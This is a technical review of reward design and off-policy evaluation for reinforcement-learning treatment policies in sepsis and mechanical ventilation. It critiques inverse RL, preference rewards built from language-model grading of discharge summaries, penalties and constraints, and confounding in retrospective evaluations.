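$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp[\beta\,Q_w(s,a)]}{\sum_{a'} \exp[\beta\,Q_w(s,a')]}$$

Here Q_w(s, a) is the value of dose *a* in state *s* under the weights *w*, and β measures how reliably clinicians pick the best dose. At β = 0 they choose at random. At β = 1, if there are only two doses and one is worth 1 point more than the other, they choose the better one 73% of the time. The algorithm looks for the weights that make the recorded doses most probable.

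The method therefore depends on clinicians having acted nearly optimally. If the doctors in a hospital habitually give too much fluid, the algorithm learns a reward that favors heavy fluid use, and a policy trained on that reward repeats the habit. Tan and colleagues argue that this assumption often fails because clinicians' expertise, hospitals' protocols and patients themselves vary.

Unrecorded decisions to end life support cause a further problem, because the algorithm may infer from them that clinicians consider low blood pressure acceptable.

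Even perfect decisions would be consistent with more than one reward. Potential-based shaping shifts the values of all doses in a state by the same amount, so two rewards that differ only by a shaping term explain the decisions equally well. Most sepsis reward formulas use changes in a score, which are close to a shaping term. An inferred weight on SOFA is therefore weak evidence of how much clinicians care about SOFA.

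### Seven sepsis rewards with inferred weights

Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, applied inverse reinforcement learning to 14,012 MIMIC-III patients, with hourly steps and a 5-by-5 grid of doses. They used data on deaths as well as clinicians' decisions. They first used a separate tree-based model to find the measurements most closely related to death, which were the pressure of oxygen in arterial blood and the prothrombin time (how long blood takes to clot). They then combined these with measurements from the sepsis guidelines in seven different rewards and used inverse reinforcement learning to adjust the weights in each.

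| Measurements whose changes the reward uses | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|
| SOFA and quick SOFA (a short bedside version) | 14.5% |
| Blood pressure and lactate | 17.2% |
| Blood oxygen and clotting time | 14.7% |
| Both SOFA scores, blood pressure and lactate | 14.1% |
| Both SOFA scores, blood oxygen and clotting time | 13.9% |
| Blood pressure, lactate, blood oxygen and clotting time | 11.3% |
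| All of these | 12.2% |
| Clinicians' own treatment | 14.5% |

Yu and Huang conclude that blood oxygen and clotting time are important and that a good reward balances short-term effects against mortality. Oddly, though, a reward based on blood pressure and lactate gave the worst policy, and one based on blood oxygen and clotting time did no better than clinicians, yet combining all four gave the best. A swing of almost 6 percentage points could also mean that the learning process is unstable, which the published confidence intervals, of about half a point either way, would not capture.

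Yu and Huang also estimated mortality indirectly, by estimating each policy's return and reading the mortality off a curve of mortality against return. This method can mislead even with unlimited data. Their pairs of return and mortality lie close to a single line, which suggests that they used one curve for all seven rewards. If so, doubling a reward's weights would double a positive return and lower the estimated mortality without changing any of the policy's doses.

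A more basic doubt arises because the learned policies recommended about 40% less fluid and 35% less vasopressor than clinicians gave. If the clinicians were nearly optimal and the inferred rewards captured their goals, the best policies for those rewards should have resembled the clinicians' practice. So either the clinicians were far from optimal, which undermines the method, or the inferred rewards don't capture their goals.

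### Learning from comparisons between patients

Preference learning does not assume that the recorded doses were good. It starts from judgements about which of two patients had the better course, and finds a reward that gives that patient the higher return. The usual link between the two is the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians also use to rank competitors from the results of their matches:

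$$P(i \text{ went better than } j) = \frac{\exp(R_i)}{\exp(R_i)+\exp(R_j)}$$

The return, *R*, is the sum of a patient's rewards over the episode. If two patients have equal returns, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A 1-point difference raises the chance for the patient with the higher return to 73%, and a 2-point difference raises it to 88%.

Collecting enough judgements from clinicians is expensive, so Tan and colleagues use a language model to extract them from discharge summaries. Their method, CN-PR (Clinical Narrative-informed Preference Rewards), uses GPT-OSS-120B to grade the patient's course in each summary from 1 (rapid death) to 5 (good recovery), rather than to write the reward's code as a language model does in *medR*. The model also gives each summary a relevance score *η* between 0 and 1, which is low if the summary contains little about sepsis treatment.

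A neural network then learns a reward for each combination of state and dose. For a pair of patients with grades *y*, where patient *i* has the higher grade, training minimises

$$(y_i-y_j)\,\eta_i\,\eta_j\,\log\left[1+\exp\left(m_{ij}-(R_i-R_j)\right)\right]$$

The loss is small once patient *i*'s return exceeds patient *j*'s by more than the margin *m*, which grows with the difference in grades. A pair graded 5 and 1 has twice the weight of a pair graded 5 and 3 if the summaries are equally relevant.

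The grades still determine how much one difference in outcome counts relative to another. A prolonged death has grade 2 and a partial recovery grade 4, while survival with little recovery has grade 3 and a good recovery grade 5. Training gives both two-grade differences the same weight and margin, although only the first is between death and survival. Zhao argues more generally that learning a reward from preferences or language still requires a choice of values, and recommends that each part of the reward be traceable to a stakeholder's statement.

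CN-PR makes many of these choices in its instructions to the language model. For example, a move to hospice care or a decision to limit treatment strongly favours grade 3, so a patient who chose comfort care and received it would usually count as having a poor outcome.

Rescaling the rewards after training can also undo some of the ranking the network learned. Tan and colleagues clip extreme rewards, then pass each reward through a tanh curve to keep it between −1 and 1. This preserves the order of single rewards but not always of their sums. With a scale of 1, the total for a patient with rewards of 3 and 0 falls from 3 to 1.0, while the total for a patient with two rewards of 1.4 falls from 2.8 to 1.8, so the second patient now ranks higher.

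### How CN-PR compared with other rewards

Three clinicians graded 150 of the summaries to check the language model, which agreed with a clinician about as well as two clinicians agreed with each other. Tan and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which equals 1 for perfect agreement and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. It was 0.910 between the model and a clinician and 0.917 between two clinicians. Two clinicians gave exactly the same grade only 74% of the time, and the model and a clinician did so 72% of the time. Much of the high kappa may come from the easy distinction between patients who died and patients who survived, which a mortality reward already captures.

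Tan and colleagues then trained policies on 25,370 intensive care stays from MIMIC-IV, using CQL and the same network for every policy and changing only the reward. The alternative rewards were mortality alone, SOFA and lactate with mortality, and NEWS2 with mortality. Tan and colleagues also included a policy that chose doses at random.

The researchers measured how far each patient's actual doses were from a policy's recommendations, and used regression to relate this distance to the patient's outcome. They did not compare the policies by estimated return because returns under the different rewards are not comparable. The regression adjusted for age, other illnesses and several measures of initial severity. The table shows the difference in outcome associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in distance.

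| Policy trained on | Odds of death in hospital | Days free of organ support, out of 7 | Hours until shock resolved | Fluid per 4 hours (mL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CN-PR | × 1.62 | −0.84 | +7.8 | +61 |
| SOFA, lactate and mortality | × 1.65 | −0.64 | +5.4 | +17 |
| Mortality | × 1.65 | −0.62 | +5.1 | +18 |
| NEWS2 and mortality | × 1.36 | −0.49 | +6.5 | +32 |
| Nothing (random doses) | × 0.99 | +0.21 | −4.2 | +15 |

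Patients whose doses differed more from CN-PR's recommendations died more often, and this link was about as strong as it was for the policies trained on mortality. These patients also spent less time free of organ support and took longer to recover from shock, and both links were stronger for CN-PR than for any other policy. The pattern was broadly the same in 4,404 patients from an Amsterdam database. Tan and colleagues present these results as associations and say that confounding may remain.

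Results for the random policy suggest that a good deal of confounding by severity remains after adjustment. The policy's recommendations contain no medical knowledge, yet patients whose doses were further from them came out of shock 4.2 hours sooner. This is likely because patients who received no drugs, many of whom were only mildly ill, were the furthest from the random policy. A dose of zero is on average 2 bins away from a random dose, compared with 1.2 bins for a dose in the middle bin. In the Amsterdam data, distance from random doses was associated with 27% higher odds of death. Tan and colleagues describe the random policy's associations as weak or inconsistent, but several are too large to be chance.

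The same effect could favour CN-PR, which recommends minimal treatment for milder cases. Patients whose treatment was close to this policy needed little treatment and would have recovered sooner anyway. For fluid, the association is partly arithmetic, because when a policy recommends low doses, patients whose treatment departs from it have mostly received higher ones.

Confounding can also enter the reward itself, because the network's inputs include the dose as well as the patient's state. Among patients with SOFA scores below 5, the learned reward was lower for higher doses of both drugs. Higher doses may have harmed these patients, or clinicians may have given higher doses to those who were sicker than their scores suggested. A reward based only on the patient's condition could not penalise a dose directly.

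The notes' contribution is clearer in the returns. CN-PR's return had a correlation of 0.59 with a score for discharge destination, which ran from 0 (death or hospice) to 7 (home), compared with about 0.4 for the other rewards. Its correlation with mortality was weaker than the mortality reward's (−0.57 versus −0.64). When Tan and colleagues shuffled the grades between patients and retrained the reward, the correlations almost vanished, so the grades do contain information. However, the discharge result is not fully independent of the grading, because the summaries usually state where the patient went and the language model's instructions include how to interpret it.

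### VentPilot

VentPilot recommends ventilator settings, using offline reinforcement learning on patient records together with the preferences of intensive care doctors. Lee and colleagues published it in the *Journal of Intensive Care* on 1 October 2026. The study included 4,296 adults, according to Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026), an article by a researcher whose group works on these methods. Lee and colleagues developed the system on 3,002 of the adults and tested it on the rest, 283 at Seoul National University Hospital and 1,011 at the Mayo Clinic.

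Patients whose care was closer to VentPilot's recommendations had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in the Seoul group and 3.1 more in the Mayo group. These would be very large benefits if VentPilot had caused them, but nobody treated these patients on its advice. Lee and colleagues compared patients whose doctors chose settings close to VentPilot's with patients whose doctors chose others, and weighted the records to make the two sets of patients more alike. Nonalgorithmic points out that doctors may agree with VentPilot more often when patients are easier to manage.

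A difference of this size can arise even if the settings have no effect. Suppose that half the patients are easy to ventilate and average 20 ventilator-free days, and the other half are difficult and average 8. If doctors' choices resemble the recommendations for 70% of the easy patients and 30% of the difficult ones, the patients whose care resembles the recommendations will average 16.4 days and the rest 11.6, a gap of 4.8 days. Weighting removes the gap only if the records show which patients are difficult.

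The 5.0 figure also comes from the smaller group, so it is less certain than the 3.1. A separate off-policy estimate favoured VentPilot over clinicians, but on the study's own reward rather than days off the ventilator. Lee and colleagues call for further clinical evaluation.

### Notes and preferences are partly surrogates

A grade based on a discharge summary partly reflects outcomes that matter directly to the patient, such as new dependence on dialysis, which a mortality reward ignores. In this respect the grade is better than lactate or SOFA. But it also depends on how the doctor described the stay, which makes it partly a surrogate.

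Doctors write discharge summaries after they know how the patient fared. The instructions for CN-PR define grade 5 partly by sepsis treatment that was "timely and effective", and doctors are more likely to describe treatment that way if the patient recovered. They may also describe the same dose of fluid as decisive or excessive, depending on what happened afterwards. More records would not remove this bias, since it affects all the summaries in the same direction.

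A researcher could avoid hindsight by showing clinicians only the record up to a decision and asking which dose they would prefer. But the answers would reflect current medical opinion, which can be wrong. Many intensive care units had adopted tight glucose control before NICE-SUGAR found that it increased deaths, and a reward learned from their doctors' preferences would have favored it.

Grades and preferences therefore need the same trial-level evidence as any other surrogate.

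### Why a large penalty is not a prohibition

Some treatments should be ruled out, however the designer obtains the reward. Zhao advises against relying only on large reward penalties to enforce hard clinical exclusions, because an algorithm can still choose an excluded treatment if other gains outweigh the penalty.

Suppose the reward is +100 for survival and −100 for death, with a penalty of 50 for a forbidden dose. In the records, five patients received this dose and all survived, while mortality after other doses was 30%. The algorithm may then estimate that the forbidden dose lowers mortality by 30 percentage points, which adds 60 points to the expected reward, and choose it despite the penalty.

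A penalty above 200 would outweigh any difference in survival, but it might never appear in an offline algorithm's training data. It appears only in records where a clinician gave the forbidden dose. If no clinician did, the network has to estimate that dose's value from other doses. This is most likely to happen with the most dangerous treatments.

Caps on the total reward also weaken penalties. Under Wu and colleagues' limits, and ignoring the surrogate terms, breaking a guideline lowers the reward by 1 point for a patient who survives but by only 0.5 for one who dies.

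### Forbidding doses directly

A designer can instead remove forbidden doses from the list before the algorithm chooses. The restriction also has to apply in the Bellman update, so that the maximum covers only the doses A(*s′*) that are permitted in the next state:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a' \in A(s')} Q(s',a')$$

If the designer blocks a dose only when the finished policy makes a recommendation, the values of earlier doses are still calculated as if the blocked dose were available later. The policy may then lead a patient into a state where the planned treatment depends on the blocked dose.

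Roggeveen and colleagues rewarded their ventilator policy for gas exchange and survival, and also restricted it to prevent potentially hazardous actions. In *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL with Hybrid Actions*, the published version of the IntelliLung work, Yousuf, Li and colleagues constrained the available actions for a different reason, so that the algorithm could handle six ventilator settings at once.

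A prohibition works only if it can be expressed in the recorded data. A rule against giving more fluid to a patient with fluid in the lungs needs a variable that indicates the condition. A limit of one litre per step cannot be enforced on the usual dose grid, because the top bin covers every dose above 530 mL. The policy also needs a fallback for states in which the rules exclude every dose, such as handing the decision back to the clinician.

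### Limits on averages

Some harms come from a series of doses that are each acceptable. Constrained optimisation deals with these by setting a limit on a total or an average. The algorithm maximises the expected return from the reward, J_R, while keeping the expected amount of some harm, J_C, below a limit *d*:

$$\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

A common method maximises J_R − λ(J_C − *d*), where J_R is the expected reward, J_C is the expected harm and *d* is the limit on harm. The algorithm raises λ while the policy exceeds the limit and lowers λ when harm is below it. This resembles adding a penalty of size λ to the reward, but the designer chooses the acceptable amount of harm and the algorithm works out the penalty. Clinicians can discuss a limit such as "fluid overload in no more than 5% of patients" more easily than a weight of −0.125.

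Mortality can also serve as the limit. A policy could maximise days free of organ support, provided its estimated mortality is no higher than the clinicians'. This requires one mortality estimate for the whole policy instead of one for every dose in every state, which makes far better use of the data. But the estimate still comes from patients who were not treated by the policy, so the limit is only as reliable as the off-policy evaluation used to estimate mortality.

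A limit on average harm can also allow serious harm to a few patients. A policy meets the 5% limit if it causes no overload in nine tenths of patients and overload in half of the remaining tenth. Zhao warns that limits on expected harm may not be enough when a rare violation is severe, and suggests adding limits on individual actions and leaving authority with clinicians.

### Avoiding dead ends

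*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi et al., 2021) uses reinforcement learning to find treatments to avoid. It defines a dead end as a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows.

To find dead ends, they train a network with a reward of −1 for death, 0 otherwise and no discounting. With these rewards, −Q(*s*, *a*) is the lowest risk of death that the best later treatment could achieve after dose *a*. It equals 1 if the dose is certain to lead to a dead end. If the dose leads to a dead end with probability *p*, the risk of death is at least *p*, so 1 + Q(*s*, *a*) is at most 1 − *p*. Fatemi and colleagues therefore limit how often a policy may choose each dose:

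$$\pi(a \mid s) \le 1 + Q(s,a)$$

Here π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the policy chooses dose *a* in state *s*. The rule excludes a dose that always leads to a dead end. For a dose that does so 20% of the time, the rule is weak, since the policy may still choose it in up to 80% of cases. A hospital would probably want a stricter threshold. A second network, trained with a reward of +1 for recovery, provides a check, because its estimate of the chance of recovery should be zero at a dead end.

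This approach uses only the true outcome and requires less information from the data than finding the best dose. It is still vulnerable to confounding by severity, and decisions to withdraw life support can create apparent dead ends. A warning based on such records could lead clinicians to stop treating a patient who might have recovered.

### Letting surrogates narrow the choice

In *Pruning the Way to Reliable Policies*, Shirali, Schubert and Alaa (2023) first train on several rewards, including mortality and frequently measured surrogates, and discard the doses that look poor when all the rewards are considered together. They then train the final policy on mortality alone, using only the remaining doses.

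If dose A lowers lactate most and dose B lowers SOFA most, both can remain options. A dose that does worse than B on lactate, SOFA and estimated mortality can be ruled out. This doesn't require deciding how many points of SOFA equal 1 mmol/L of lactate, because a dose that is worse on every measure is worse under any positive weights.

A shorter list of doses also makes chance results less misleading. In the earlier example with 19 patients per dose and a true mortality of 30%, cutting the list from 25 doses to 5 would raise the lowest estimated mortality from about 11% to about 18%, which is still far too low.

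The method can fail if the surrogates all miss the same effect of a treatment. Suppose a smaller volume of fluid saves lives by preventing breathing trouble several days later, but lowers lactate and SOFA more slowly. With only 19 patients per dose, its estimated mortality may also look worse by chance. Pruning would then remove the best dose before the final stage, so training on mortality could not recover it.

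## Checking the learned policy against the true outcome

A policy can respect every limit in its design and still not help patients. To find out whether it does, it makes sense to check for errors in the data first, because they can invalidate everything that follows:

1. Confirm that the measurements paired with each dose came before it.
2. Estimate mortality and other outcomes left out of the reward, and report how many patients the estimate really rests on.
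3. Run the same evaluation on policies that should do badly, such as random doses.
4. Retrain the policy with other plausible rewards and see whether its advice changes.
5. Test the policy with clinicians and then with patients.

### Measurements that came after the dose

Many researchers who divide a record into 4-hour steps pair the average measurements for each step with the drugs given during that step. Nobody knows the average blood pressure for 8:00 to 12:00 until noon, so a clinician can't have used it to choose a dose at 9:00. The average may also already include the effect of that dose.

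This mistake shifts any reward that uses the next measurement. Here is a patient whose clinician starts a vasopressor at noon:

| | 8:00–12:00 | 12:00–16:00 | 16:00–20:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasopressor | none | started | same dose |
| Average pressure (mmHg) | 60 | 75 | 75 |

With the wrong pairing, the reward for a dose is the change in pressure from its own step to the next. The 15 mmHg rise then becomes the reward for giving no vasopressor in the morning, and starting the drug receives no reward. Sun and Tang pair each step's measurements with the doses in the following step, so the rise becomes the reward for starting the drug. Under the wrong pairing, a terminal reward for survival still goes to the right patient, but the algorithm links it to doses in the wrong states.

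Tang and colleagues described the mistake, which Tang had made in earlier work, in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026. According to Emory University, where Tang works, they found it in 80% of the sepsis treatment papers they examined. In their simulations, policies trained on misaligned data overtreated or undertreated in nearly half of patient states and did not change mortality. Shifting the doses by one step corrected the mistake, and mortality then fell by 8–10%. That benefit depends on the simulator and is not a forecast for real patients. The mistake is one of logic, and readers can check for it in a study's code.

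Test data with the same misalignment will not reveal the problem. In a similar case, *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, a simulated trial from 2026, found that policies trained on records resampled to a fixed schedule adapted poorly to the irregular intervals at which clinicians make decisions. Standard retrospective evaluation could not detect this when researchers had resampled the test data in the same way.

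### Scoring a policy with its own reward

Training searches for the policy with the highest estimated return. If that policy then scores higher than clinicians on the same reward, the optimisation has worked. A policy trained to raise patients' sodium levels would also score higher than clinicians on a sodium reward, but that score would not show that it saves lives.

Liu, Greenstein and colleagues report that their policy had a significantly higher value than clinicians' practice, but note that they built it to maximise that value. More surprisingly, in the same comparison, a policy that gave no vasopressors and the least possible fluid scored about as well as clinicians. Many patients needed little treatment, but some were in septic shock, so this suggests that the evaluation could not separate the effect of treatment from the severity of illness.

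Using a surrogate to score a policy has the same weakness. *EHR-MPC* (2026) evaluates a sepsis policy by how much SOFA improves between steps. A good result would show that SOFA is likely to improve, but in trials, effects on SOFA have been only loosely related to effects on mortality.

Researchers should score every candidate policy on the same true outcomes, whatever reward it was trained on. For sepsis, these could be death within 90 days, days free of organ support and new dependence on dialysis, along with harms such as fluid overload and abnormal heart rhythms. If a composite reward included mortality, the study should still report mortality separately.

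When researchers compare many candidate policies using noisy estimates, the best estimate tends to be too favorable by chance. Zhao recommends comparing policies on patients whose data were not used to tune them.

### Weighted importance sampling

The best-known method of off-policy evaluation gives more weight to patients whose clinicians happened to act as the new policy would. Let π be the new policy and *b* the clinicians' behaviour policy. Patient *i* has the outcome $G_i$, here 1 for survival and 0 for death, and the weight

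$$w_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})}{b(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})}, \qquad \hat V = \frac{\sum_i w_i G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose clinicians choose between a high and a low dose twice for each patient. They choose the high dose 40% of the time, and the new policy would choose it 80% of the time. Each high dose in the record multiplies a patient's weight by 0.8/0.4 = 2, and each low dose multiplies it by 0.2/0.6 = 1/3.

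| Patient | Doses received | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | high, high | 4.00 | survived |
| B | high, low | 0.67 | survived |
| C | low, high | 0.67 | died |
| D | low, low | 0.11 | survived |
| E | low, low | 0.11 | died |

Three of the five patients survived, but the weighted estimate of survival under the new policy is 86%. If patient A had died, it would have been 14%. The effective sample size measures this dependence on a few patients:

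$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Here it is 1.8, so the five patients provide about as much information as two patients treated under the new policy.

In this example, each decision divides the effective sample size by about 0.8²/0.4 + 0.2²/0.6 = 1.67. The table shows roughly how large the effective sample is for 20,000 patients when clinicians choose the high dose 40% of the time.

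| Policy's chance of choosing the high dose | After 2 decisions | After 18 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18,400 | 9,600 |
| 60% | 14,700 | 1,250 |
| 70% | 10,600 | 65 |
| 80% | 7,200 | 2 |

Many learned policies always recommend a single dose in each state. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) points out that any patient who received a different dose even once then has a weight of zero. If clinicians agreed with such a policy 80% of the time at each of 18 decisions, about 360 of the 20,000 patients would have a nonzero weight. With 50% agreement, the expected number is less than one.

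Effective samples in real studies can be just as small. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* reports an effective sample of 2.46 out of 500 patients for a model fitted to clinicians' own doses. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, found an effective sample of 0.21% in a study of stroke treatment with only two decisions per patient, where some treatments were rare. Rhee suggests not relying on importance sampling when the effective sample is below 10%.

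To make the estimate more stable, Sun and Tang cap the weights and evaluate a softened policy that follows the learned recommendation 90% of the time and clinicians' habits the other 10%. Both steps reduce the influence of a few patients, but the estimate is then for a policy closer to current practice than the one the algorithm learned.

A more transparent option is to evaluate the policy over fewer decisions. If the policy in the last row of the table made only the first six decisions and clinicians made the rest, the effective sample size would be about 930 instead of 2. Shorter sequences can also make the treatment groups more comparable. Spear and colleagues found that limiting sepsis episodes to 8 steps improved the balance between treatment groups, although other limits did not always help.

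Surrogates can make this kind of evaluation look more reliable than it is. Wu and colleagues also report a per-decision version of the method, which weights each reward only by the doses given up to that point. The change in lactate after the first dose then requires a match on only that dose, while survival still requires a match on every dose because it comes after the last one. As a result, the confidence interval for lactate can be narrow even when the estimate of mortality is almost worthless.

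### Fitted Q-evaluation and doubly robust estimates

Fitted Q-evaluation estimates a policy's value without multiplying weights together. It resembles the Bellman update used in training, but it assumes that the next dose comes from the policy under evaluation and not from a search for the highest value:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\,Q(s',a')$$

The reward in this update can differ from the training reward. A researcher can take a policy trained on lactate, set *r* to 1 for survival and 0 otherwise, and estimate how many patients would survive under that policy.

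In about 450 training runs on the stroke data, Rhee found that the Q-values left over from training were 5 to 131 times the estimates from fitted Q-evaluation. Rhee also cites earlier work by Tang and Wiens, in which fitted Q-evaluation ranked policies in nearly the right order (rank correlation 0.89), while the training values ranked them poorly (below 0.3). But fitted Q-evaluation still has to extrapolate for doses that clinicians rarely gave, and its estimates are biased if the network cannot represent the true values.

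Doubly robust methods use weights to correct the errors of a value model. For a single decision, the estimate is

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[\hat V_\pi(s_i) + \frac{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}{b(a_i \mid s_i)}\left(G_i - \hat Q(s_i,a_i)\right)\right]$$

The first term is the model's prediction for the patient under the new policy. The second compares the patient's actual outcome with the model's prediction for the dose the patient received. With enough data, the estimate is correct if either the model or the weights are correct. However, extreme weights make the corrections extreme.

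All three methods assume that the recorded state contains every factor that influenced both the dose and the outcome. Zhao recommends using at least two kinds of estimator and treating disagreement between them as a finding. Agreement is weaker evidence, because unrecorded severity can bias all the estimators in the same direction.

### Early criticisms of the AI Clinician

Gottesman and colleagues published their warnings in May 2018, five months before the AI Clinician appeared. Their co-authors included Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, who led the AI Clinician project. The tests used data from 19,275 MIMIC patients, with the same number of states and the same rewards as the AI Clinician.

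The unweighted estimates spanned a range many orders of magnitude wider than the possible −100 to +100. Estimates from a model of how patients respond were steadier but far too optimistic. With a discount factor of 0.95 and an average of 13 steps, the clinicians' mortality of 21% corresponds to a value of 30. A value of 50 would mean that nobody dies, and a value of 70 would require both no deaths and the average stay to fall to about seven steps.

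A weighted doubly robust estimate favoured the learned policy over clinicians. Weighted importance sampling, which did not use the optimistic model, showed no clear advantage for the learned policy. Policies that gave random doses or no treatment had median values close to the others, so the data were insufficient to establish which policy was best.

Applying the same conversion to the AI Clinician's results in the eRI database, where Komorowski and colleagues estimated values of 84.5 for their policy and 56.9 for clinicians, gives mortality of about 8% and 22% without discounting. Both figures would be lower with discounting. A fall of 14 percentage points from adjusting two existing treatments would be extraordinary, since the choice of fluid in the 6S trial changed mortality by 8 points. Much of the difference is more likely due to errors in the evaluation.

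Jeter and colleagues criticised the AI Clinician in 2019. According to Sun and Tang, one objection was to the length of its 4-hour steps. The criticism had little effect on practice. Of 13 sepsis studies that Sun and Tang list, 11 used 4-hour steps, and one of those also tried 1-hour steps.

### Removing initial severity from the outcome

Sepsis researchers could copy a check used in the stroke study. Rhee trained policies to choose drugs that prevent blood clots, using records of 44,894 patients from 20 South Korean hospitals. The main outcome was the patient's score three months after the stroke on the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). With a reward based on this scale and a penalty for early deterioration, fitted Q-evaluation estimated that the policy outperformed physicians by 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). One point on the scale corresponds to 0.167, so the apparent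 gain was only 6% of a point.

Rhee then predicted each patient's outcome from information available before treatment and subtracted the prediction from the actual outcome. After Rhee adjusted the early penalty in the same way, the advantage fell to 0.0025 and was no longer statistically significant. The adjusted reward also omitted an extra penalty for death and a bonus for an excellent recovery, which could explain part of the fall.

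A second comparison, based on outcomes after one year, avoids that complication. The policy's estimated advantage was 0.0133 when the reward subtracted the average outcome of all patients, and −0.0004 when it subtracted each patient's predicted outcome.

A prediction from baseline information doesn't depend on later treatment, so subtracting it changes every policy's true value by the same amount and leaves the true difference between two policies unchanged. Because the estimated difference disappeared, it probably came from patients' initial condition or from errors in the evaluation. Rhee calls this problem reward-embedded confounding.

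A standard sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding had given a reassuring result for the original three-month estimate, and so missed the problem. The study is a preprint based on one registry, and almost nothing in the recorded state changed between its two decisions. Still, the check takes little work. In a sepsis study, a researcher could subtract each patient's predicted mortality at admission from the terminal reward and repeat the evaluation.

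### Retraining under other rewards

Zhao argues that testing the policy's sensitivity to the reward should be a primary analysis. If a small change in the reward weights leads to a very different policy, the reward has a problem that picking the policy with the best score does not solve.

For sepsis, reasonable alternative rewards would include mortality alone, mortality with potential-based shaping, the chosen composite with its surrogate weights halved or doubled, and a composite with a different surrogate. The researcher can then compare the doses that the resulting policies recommend for each recorded state and ask clinicians to review the cases where the doses differ most.

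Policies trained with the same reward can still disagree. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 states, then repeated the procedure with different random starting points for the sorting. The resulting policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. When they used 200 states, agreement with the original fell to 14%. Before comparing two rewards, researchers should measure how much policies differ when they retrain with the same one. If those policies agree only 26% of the time, similar agreement between policies trained with different rewards is not evidence that the choice of reward made a difference.

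Averages can also hide changes within a subgroup. When Liu, Greenstein and colleagues added a reward for falls in predicted mortality, overall vasopressor use fell in patients with sepsis or septic shock, but doses shifted slightly higher in those who had sepsis without shock. The share of clinicians' doses that the analysis rejected as inferior fell from 69.9% to 64.0%. Both figures are hard to believe, because they would mean clinicians chose a clearly worse dose most of the time.

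Researchers can check an evaluation by using it to score policies that choose doses at random. *Position* (2024), a critical reassessment of reinforcement learning for treatment decisions, found that random policies sometimes outperformed learned ones, depending on the evaluation method and the reward.

Even if policies trained on different rewards recommend the same treatment, that recommendation may be wrong, because the policies all learned from the same records and may share the same confounding.

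### Plots of agreement with clinicians

Many papers plot mortality against the difference between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommends. In the AI Clinician's plot, mortality was lowest where the two matched. Wang and colleagues report that mortality was mostly lower when the difference was small. A useless policy can produce the same pattern, so such plots don't establish that following the policy saves lives.

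Imagine a drug that has no effect on survival:

| | Patients | Received no drug | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 | 80% | 10% |
| Severe | 100 | 20% | 40% |

A policy that never gives the drug agrees with clinicians for 80 mild and 20 severe cases, and 16% of these patients die. It disagrees for 20 mild and 80 severe cases, and 34% of these patients die. Mortality is less than half as high among patients whose treatment matched the policy, even though the drug did not affect any patient's survival.

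Severity can also explain why mortality rises on both sides of the plot. A patient can receive far more vasopressor than recommended only if the clinician gave a high dose, which usually means the patient was very ill. A patient can receive far less than recommended only if the policy recommended a high dose, which it would mostly do for very ill patients. Both ends of the plot therefore contain the sickest patients, whether or not the recommendations are good.

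Comparisons between hospitals have the same weakness. In Rhee's data, hospitals whose physicians agreed less with the policy appeared to have more to gain from it (correlation −0.50), but this correlation was almost zero once the reward no longer reflected patients' initial condition.

Comparing patients with similar severity at the time of each decision makes the plot fairer, but only for severity that the records capture. Drawing the same plot for a no-treatment policy and a random-dose policy also helps. If those curves look as good as the learned policy's, the plot provides no support for the learned policy.

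### The evidence ladder

*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, September 2026) arranges the evidence for a policy in six rungs. The right-hand column below applies them to a surrogate reward.

| Rung | Question | What to look for with a surrogate reward |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Is the decision problem clinically realistic? | Evidence that links the surrogate to patient benefit |
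| Identification | Can the records support the comparison? | Correct timing and enough patients on the recommended doses |
| Estimation | Would expected outcomes improve? | Estimated mortality, not only estimated return |
| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | Similar advice under other weights and surrogates |
| Prospective study | Does the policy help in practice? | Patients' outcomes, not only their measurements |
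| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last after deployment? | A surrogate that still predicts outcomes as care changes |

Higher levels of evidence depend on the lower ones but don't replace them. For example, a trial may show that a policy lowers lactate without establishing that lowering lactate was the right goal.

Zhao proposes that each study include an "evidence card", which would name the highest rung of the ladder the study reached and list every part of the reward, the evidence for each surrogate, and the share of recommendations based on too little data. This would make it harder to present a high estimated return as a clinical improvement. The ladder is one researcher's framework, based on a narrative review, and no one has shown that policies that pass its lower rungs succeed more often in trials.

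Prospective testing has several stages. In a silent trial, the system runs on current patients but clinicians don't see its advice. This can reveal missing data and unsafe recommendations before anyone acts on them, but it cannot show that patients benefit. In later studies, clinicians see the advice and researchers compare outcomes, preferably with random assignment.

### Prospective studies

Zhao's review of the literature through 2025 found that most work on healthcare policies was retrospective. Mobile health studies used random assignment more often, but many measured immediate changes in behaviour rather than lasting health.

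A trial reported in 2023 tested RL-DITR, a system for adjusting insulin in people with type 2 diabetes, in 16 hospital patients. Their average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, but glucose is a surrogate and the trial had no comparison group. Hospital patients with high glucose usually improve when staff adjust their insulin carefully, so the trial is stronger evidence that the system is feasible than that it is better than a doctor.

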